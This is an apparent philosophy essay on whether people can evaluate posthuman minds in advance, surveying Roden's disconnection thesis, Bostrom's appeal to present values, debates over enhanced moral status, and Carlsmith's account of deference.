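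Science might eventually supply probabilities before anyone has had the experience. In a footnote, Paul allows that Jackson's Mary, who knows all of science, could perhaps work out which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause in her, but sets this aside because ordinary people have no such knowledge. The designers of a posthuman brain might have some of it, and might be able to show that the brain's owner would be delighted with her new life. But if they could make a person delighted with almost any life, her predicted delight would be no better a reason to accept the new brain than the contentment in Paul's lobotomy example is to accept a lobotomy.

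Callard's aspirant would have no teacher, but she might still manage if the change came in small steps. She could extend her hearing slightly, live with it for a year, and then decide whether to go further. Each step would give her first-hand evidence about the next. However, her values might change along the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about love, where no single coffee or dinner transforms anyone but decades together do. After forty steps, each of which she approved, she might have a life she would have refused at the start. Some changes may also have no halfway stage at which to stop and think.

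Becoming posthuman would be safer to try if doctors could reverse the change. A person could spend a month as a posthuman, return, and decide whether to go back. But if she needed the altered brain to remember or imagine what the month was like, she would lose that ability when she changed back. If she had left herself a note saying it was wonderful, she might understand what she had meant no better than anyone else would.

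## Evaluating posthuman minds in advance

Someone who decides to become posthuman takes most of the risk herself, but people who create posthumans also put everyone else and the beings they create at risk. They therefore have good reason to judge beforehand what those beings would be like. Roden (2013) argues in *The Disconnection Thesis* that the creators probably cannot judge this in advance, and that they therefore have an interest in creating some posthumans.

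### The posthuman impasse

Roden considers two policies for a society whose technology might produce posthumans. The society could *account* for them, by judging whether they would be good or bad before deciding what to build. Or it could *discount* them, and consider only what its technology will do for humans and slightly enhanced humans.

Roden thinks it is irresponsible to discount posthumans, because our actions would have led to them and they might drive everyone else to extinction. But evaluating them may be impossible, since they might have thoughts we could not follow, or experiences so unlike ours that we could not tell whether their lives were worth living. He calls this double bind the *posthuman impasse*, and in his 2010 paper he described it as a duty to "evaluate the unevaluable".

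Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. A doctor who cannot ask an unconscious patient where it hurts still has to check the patient's pulse. Similarly, if people can evaluate only some things about posthumans, they still have a duty to evaluate those things.

Roden uses an example from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which a system called Economics 2.0 replaces human trade. Software agents make deals too quickly for anyone with a personal consciousness to keep up, and inhabited planets become raw material. Stross can decide that this is dreadful because he wrote the book, but Roden thinks people who met real posthumans could not be so sure. They could not even assume that a world with posthumans and no humans would be worse than one with humans and no posthumans. He may be right about that comparison, but readers can object to what happens to the inhabitants without understanding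 the software agents.

### Posthumans as runaway technology

To find a way out of the impasse, Roden first defines "posthuman". He starts from a network he calls the *Wide Human*, which consists of biological humans and everything that both depends on the network and contributes to it, such as cities, languages, farm animals and toothbrushes. People depend on the network too. For example, nobody could do long division without a number system that other people had invented.

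Roden defines a being as posthuman if technical change has enabled it, or one of its ancestors, to leave this network and function without it. The ancestors may be biological, artificial or a mixture. In *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), he adds that only agents count, because otherwise a phone would become posthuman as soon as nobody had a use for it.

If a company sends self-repairing machines to mine an asteroid, they belong to the Wide Human as long as they need spare parts from Earth. They become posthuman if they come to make every part themselves, build more machines and pursue purposes of their own, even if they are not very intelligent. A woman whose altered genes make her more intelligent than anyone else alive is not posthuman in this sense as long as she still buys her food from a shop. So a posthuman need not differ from us in kind, and the definition leaves open how it thinks.

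The definition also does not specify a trait that all humans have and all posthumans lack. Roden compares the split to the formation of a new species, which can happen when one population becomes isolated from another. The philosopher Nicholas Agar had similarly proposed defining posthumans as those who no longer interbreed with humans. Roden finds Agar's definition too narrow, because laboratories may one day move genes between species routinely, and artificial posthumans might not reproduce sexually.

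### Minds that do not think in sentences

One of Roden's examples involves minds that differ in kind from ours. Humans have *propositional attitudes*, states such as the belief that Lima is in Peru, whose content a sentence can express. Roden imagines technology that lets people share "non-symbolic workspaces", which support a rich form of thinking without words. If these worked well enough, people might stop using language. Davidson and some other philosophers hold that nobody can have beliefs without language, so the descendants of these people might lose the ability to believe anything. They would also have gained an ability we have no concept of, and it is hard to say whether the exchange would be an improvement.

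A being like this could not promise to repay a loan on Friday, because a promise has to specify what the person making it will do. Since it also could not break a promise, it would be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Roden thinks such beings and humans might be unable to take part in each other's societies, so the two populations would separate. This could happen slowly, and some of the new thinkers might still be able to hold a conversation with us.

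He also considers Vinge's suggestion that posthumans might have no lasting sense of self. A being without one might not experience itself as having a life that could go well or badly. Liberal ethics puts great weight on people's freedom to form and revise their own idea of a good life, and it is unclear what that freedom would mean for such a being.

### Listing what posthumans would lose

If every human must have certain traits, people could evaluate posthumans by asking which of those traits the posthumans had lost. Roden calls this the *apophatic method*, after theologians who describe God only by negation. For example, someone might hold that humans are necessarily moral persons, able to deliberate and choose for themselves. One way to become posthuman would then be to lose this ability, and if only persons are sources of moral value, the change would be a clear loss.

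He rejects it because he doubts that humans have an essence. Biologists explain how species arise by appealing to differences between individuals, not essences. Leaving the Wide Human also doesn't imply that a being has lost any particular trait.

People can list what a posthuman mind would lose without believing in a human essence. A drug that destroyed the capacity for affection would take away something valuable, whether or not every human must have it. But such a list describes a mind only by what it lacks, so it leaves out whatever replaces the lost traits. Adults have lost a small child's ability to learn a language without an accent, but nobody could judge adulthood from a list of such losses.

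### Learning by creating them

Roden thinks the morally important features of posthumans are probably *diachronically emergent*. This means nobody can work them out from the starting conditions, and people can discover them only by letting the process run. After it has run once, they can predict what will happen if it runs again. His reasons are that posthumans would be unprecedented, that many unrelated technologies might lead to them, and that engineers can be sure a new technology is feasible only when they have a working prototype.

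The rest of the argument is that we ought to evaluate the posthumans our technology may produce, and we can do so only once they exist. So we have an interest in creating them, or in becoming posthuman ourselves if that would help us understand them.

This does not follow if the duty to evaluate posthumans applies only if we produce some. Parents have a duty to look after any child they have, but that does not give anyone a reason to have a child. Roden could reply that people do not know which technologies will lead to posthumans, so they cannot just decide not to produce any. That would be a reason to watch for posthumans and study them if they appeared, but not a reason to try to create them.

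People also know beforehand that Roden's posthumans would be able to survive without us, because that is part of his definition. Nobody could stop them just by cutting off the electricity or refusing to supply spare parts. Anyone considering whether to create them can take this into account without waiting to see what else they are like.

Creating posthumans would not guarantee that people could evaluate them, though Roden is fairly optimistic. He argues that if humans have no essence, then being unable to understand a certain kind of mind cannot be essential to them, so posthumans would not be uninterpretable in principle. The technology that created posthumans might also create go-betweens who could think in both ways. But a rat cannot understand prime numbers whether or not rats have an essence, and Roden grants that posthuman thought might be beyond anyone who had not changed to a similar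 degree. His view therefore allows for the middle version of the claim, that people with unaltered minds could never grasp a successor's thoughts.

Roden's later paper describes a more extreme example, a *hyperplastic* agent, which can change any part of its own structure as finely as it likes. If nobody can infer a creature's beliefs from its physical state, this agent could not tell what it would believe after changing itself, and so would have no use for the idea of belief. We usually make sense of others by asking what they believe and want, which would not work with a hyperplastic agent. Roden admits that such an agent may be impossible.

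### The precautionary objection

An obvious objection to creating posthumans to evaluate them is that it might be a disaster. The *precautionary principle* puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to do something that may cause widespread harm than on people who want to stop them. Anyone who wanted to create posthumans would therefore have to show that it would not go very wrong. If the important features of posthumans are emergent, nobody can show this in advance, so the principle seems to forbid creating them.

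Roden replies that if the principle ruled out everything with uncertain long-term effects, it would rule out almost every decision about technology, including a decision to give one up. A sensible version would require some evidence of possible harm before anyone took precautions, but he thinks this evidence will not exist until technology is on the verge of producing posthumans. No forecaster in the nineteenth century could have predicted the effects of George Boole's and Gottlob Frege's work in logic, on which modern programming languages depend. He concludes that even cautious people have to get into a position to recognise the danger, and that trying to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable precaution.

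His reply gives people a reason to approach the point where they could create posthumans, but not to pass it. By his own account, evidence about which technologies could produce posthumans becomes available just before they exist. A cautious society could stop there. It still wouldn't know whether the posthumans would be good or bad, so the precautionary objection would still apply.

It also matters whether people could undo the result. Suppose they give a 0.6 chance to a good outcome worth 10 and a 0.4 chance to a bad outcome worth −20, where leaving things as they are is worth 0. If they cannot undo a bad outcome, the expected value of going ahead is

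0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

If they can undo it at a cost of 1, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5.6.

People learn the same thing whether or not the experiment is reversible, but they can act on what they learn only if it is. Roden would presumably deny that anyone could supply realistic numbers. Still, reversibility helps whenever undoing a bad outcome is better than living with it.

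Roden's posthumans would be a poor subject for a reversible experiment, because people could not count on being able to shut them down. What people learned might help them decide whether to create more posthumans, or a different sort, but it would come too late to inform the decision to create the first ones. A gradual separation would be safer, since people might notice a problem while the new beings still depended on them. However, Roden later wrote that his theory gives no criteria for telling when a separation has occurred. He also described another impasse, which is that we cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman "without pre-empting our deliberation", because the change would affect who took part in the decision and what standards they used.

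### Bostrom's appeal to present values

Nick Bostrom thinks people can already judge some posthuman lives to be good. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. The capacities he considers are staying healthy, thinking, and feeling. A person still vigorous at 300 would be posthuman on this definition even if she depended on other people for everything.

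Bostrom sets aside the risks, the costs and the effects on society, and asks only whether a posthuman life could be good for the person living it. His evidence is that people already want more of the capacities a posthuman would have. In one survey, only 27 percent said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 percent of the same people said that living so long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking or alcohol. Bostrom takes this as a sign that offhand answers are unreliable, and he prefers to rely on what people choose and on those with relevant experience. He expects that most healthy 90-year-olds would like another healthy year, and they know more about being 90 than a 20-year-old does.

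He makes a similar argument about thinking. Gifted musicians seem at least as eager as anyone else to become more musical, so additional musical ability appears to remain valuable even to people who already have a lot of it. It would be odd if it stopped being valuable exactly at the upper limit of the human range.

This is a reasonable argument for going slightly beyond the human range, but it becomes weaker as the distance increases. A bather who enjoys every extra degree as the water warms from 30°C to 38°C should not conclude that she would enjoy 60°C. Bostrom also mentions that some people may have become very able because they already wanted the ability so much, in which case their wish for more would not be independent evidence of its value. He accepts that new information could defeat the argument.

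In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) uses a theory by David Lewis to connect present values to posthuman lives. According to this theory, something is a value for you if you would want to want it, provided that you knew it perfectly and thought about it as clearly as possible. Something could therefore be a value for you now even if you cannot yet appreciate it. Bostrom compares people to children who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love.

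If Lewis is right, people's present values might apply to a successor different in kind, but people would not know what those values implied. To find out, someone would have to become perfectly acquainted with posthuman life, which might require a change that also altered what she wanted. Paul's worry would then apply, because the change itself might have produced her approval of that life.

Bostrom also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon, and suggests that so much land probably contains great riches. It probably contains swamps and deserts too, and Bostrom agrees that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The size of the unexplored land is a reason to send out scouts who can come back, and Bostrom recommends careful, gradual exploration. He considers it non-negotiable to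 avoid any catastrophe that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

The posthumans Bostrom describes in most detail are not very strange. He imagines someone at her 170th birthday who enjoys new art forms, comforts friends in trouble and works to reduce the suffering of wild animals. In the 2005 paper, he compares the limits on our understanding of posthumans to our inability to visualise a 200-dimensional sphere, and says he does not need to assume that their concepts are inexpressible in human language. People can judge the life he imagines by their present values because it contains more of what they already value. A mind that no longer thinks in propositions differs from ours in more than how much of each capacity it has, so it is not clear that Bostrom's evidence applies to it.

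### Whether anyone could count for more than a person

A being's *moral status* is how much it counts in its own right compared with others, which is different from how well its life goes. A man with a miserable life has the same status as his happy neighbour. Bostrom assumes that humans and posthumans would have equal status. If posthumans had higher status, it might be right to let several humans die to save one posthuman.

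The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that any moral status is higher than that of a *person*, by which he means someone who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be held accountable by them. He thinks this is a threshold, so a wise judge has the same status as a muddled one. Making people better at reasoning would therefore not raise their status. He warns against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence", but he finds the claim that a higher status exists unconvincing unless someone can say what it would be like.

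Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that moral status may have more than one threshold, just as a language school may put students with slightly different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class but move a student up if she improves enough. He then argues that nobody can describe the next threshold. If the higher status depends on a way of reasoning, people who properly understood that way of reasoning could do it, at least slowly and with mistakes. Someone who could describe what makes *post-persons* special would therefore already be one, though perhaps a slow-witted one.

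If Agar is right, our failure to describe a higher status is almost no evidence against one, because we would expect to fail whether or not one existed. But Agar sets a high standard for what counts as a description. Someone who cannot tell musical notes apart can still explain that people with perfect pitch name notes without a reference, and can test whether somebody has it. If a higher status existed, people might be able to give at least this sort of outside description of the ability behind it. Nobody has given a convincing one, which is weak evidence for Buchanan's view.

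David DeGrazia tried to describe such beings by imagining enhanced people who are far more rational than us and hardly ever weak-willed. In *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, Buchanan answered that they would be more admirable than us but not have a higher status. He also argued that DeGrazia faces a dilemma. If more of the relevant ability always means a higher status, then some people alive today have a higher status than others. If status rises only when the ability passes a threshold, DeGrazia has not explained where that threshold is.

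Agar's positive argument is an induction from three cases. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. He sees no upper limit to practical reasoning, so he thinks there is probably a fourth status above ours. However, each step in his series depends on a new kind of ability. Sheep differ from rocks in being able to suffer, and persons differ from sheep in being able to hold one another to account. The series therefore gives little reason to expect that improving an ability persons already have would lead to a higher status. Similarly, many countries give tourists few rights, residents more and citizens the most, but this does not imply that there is a class above citizens.

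Agar would let post-persons, as better reasoners, settle whether they count for more than us, provided they were sincere. He compares this to accepting from mathematicians that 0.999…, with endless nines, equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him. But mathematicians gain nothing from this equation, while post-persons who said they counted for more than us would be judging in their own favour. Sincerity would not rule out bias, since many aristocrats sincerely believed that they counted for more than their servants.

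Agar thinks post-persons are possible but argues that creating them would be wrong. He assumes that they would always treat us as we deserved. People now carry out painful experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and monkeys are not put on the waiting list for those treatments. If post-persons had a similar right to use us, we could complain about whoever had created them but not about how they behaved. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so people can avoid the problem by not creating them.

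Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. Judging whether a harm has been compensated requires different knowledge from judging whether it has been outweighed. If post-persons shortened some human lives but cured many human diseases, people could judge by their own standards whether they had received enough in return. To judge whether benefits to post-persons outweighed the harm, people would need to know how valuable those benefits were to post-persons.

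### Better answers or different questions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deferring to minds that understand more than we do. He imagines people copying their brains onto computers and enlarging the copies until each fills a fifty-storey building. Perhaps ten million of these minds then work together for a thousand years to understand the world better.

In *concrete deference*, we expect posthuman minds to answer our questions, such as how a minimum wage affects unemployment, which drugs work against a cancer, or what the right theory of population ethics is. In *sublime deference*, we expect them to have dropped many of our questions and to be asking others that we cannot conceive of. Someone in 1500 might have expected people today to know the best methods of exorcism. Aristotle might have expected us to have a finished theory of the vegetative soul, which he thought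 was responsible for growth and nutrition. We have neither because we no longer think in those terms.

Carlsmith thinks we owe such minds both kinds of deference. He expects many present concepts to last, just as people still talk about rocks even though they now understand them in terms of particles. He thinks more questions will disappear from philosophy, where people are still confused, and he mentions consciousness and population ethics as likely cases. The dispute about post-persons could also disappear, because future thinkers might find a ranking of beings by moral status as strange as we find exorcism.

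Minds better than ours do not exist yet, so nobody can consult them, but people can hold some judgements more firmly than others. A priest who visited a feverish child in 1500 might have been wrong to blame a demon, but he was right that the child was suffering and that it would be good if the fever went down.

People also have a particular reason to defer to the minds Carlsmith describes, because those minds grew out of human minds and are trying to find out what human inquirers wanted to know. An equally clever successor with other aims might be an excellent authority on physics but a poor one on how people should live.

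### Effects on others and the worth of a life

People can judge what a successor does to beings that already exist without being able to judge whether its own life and values are good, just as the priest could judge the child's fever without a correct theory of its cause. A person needs to know something about the inhabitants of a planet to see that destroying it would be terrible for them, but she does not need to know how Economics 2.0 works. People can make this judgment now, even if nobody can know beforehand whether posthumans would destroy an inhabited planet.

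The AI researcher Murray Shanahan makes a similar distinction. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), he complains that stories portray superhuman machines as either benevolent or psychopathic, and that both are human stereotypes. But he adds that any machine that threatened human existence would be a serious concern, whether or not it fitted a stereotype.

Some effects are still hard to classify, although most deaths and most pain are clear cases. If a successor destroyed people's bodies and ran exact copies of their minds on a computer, philosophers would disagree, as they already do, about whether it had killed them.

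Judging how an outcome affects existing beings does not settle whether it is good or bad overall. Someone could argue that posthuman lives might be valuable enough to make up for the loss of human ones, and nobody can refute this by looking only at what happens to humans. However, anyone who uses this argument to justify killing people is claiming to know what posthuman lives are worth. If Roden is right that nobody can know this in advance, the argument cannot justify the killing in advance.

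The more a successor's life resembles a human one, the better people can judge whether it is going well for the successor. They have good reason to think that Bostrom's 170-year-old is doing well. Pain would probably be bad for a less humanlike being too, but people might not know how to tell whether it felt any. Shanahan imagines an artificial mind that draws no deep division between itself and the world. He connects that division with the human fear of extinction, so a mind without it might not fear its own end. It would be hard to say whether ending such a mind harmed it, or whether "harm" was the right word. Engineers who switched off the river-keeper might never find out whether they had wronged it, even though they would know after the next storm how the towns were affected.
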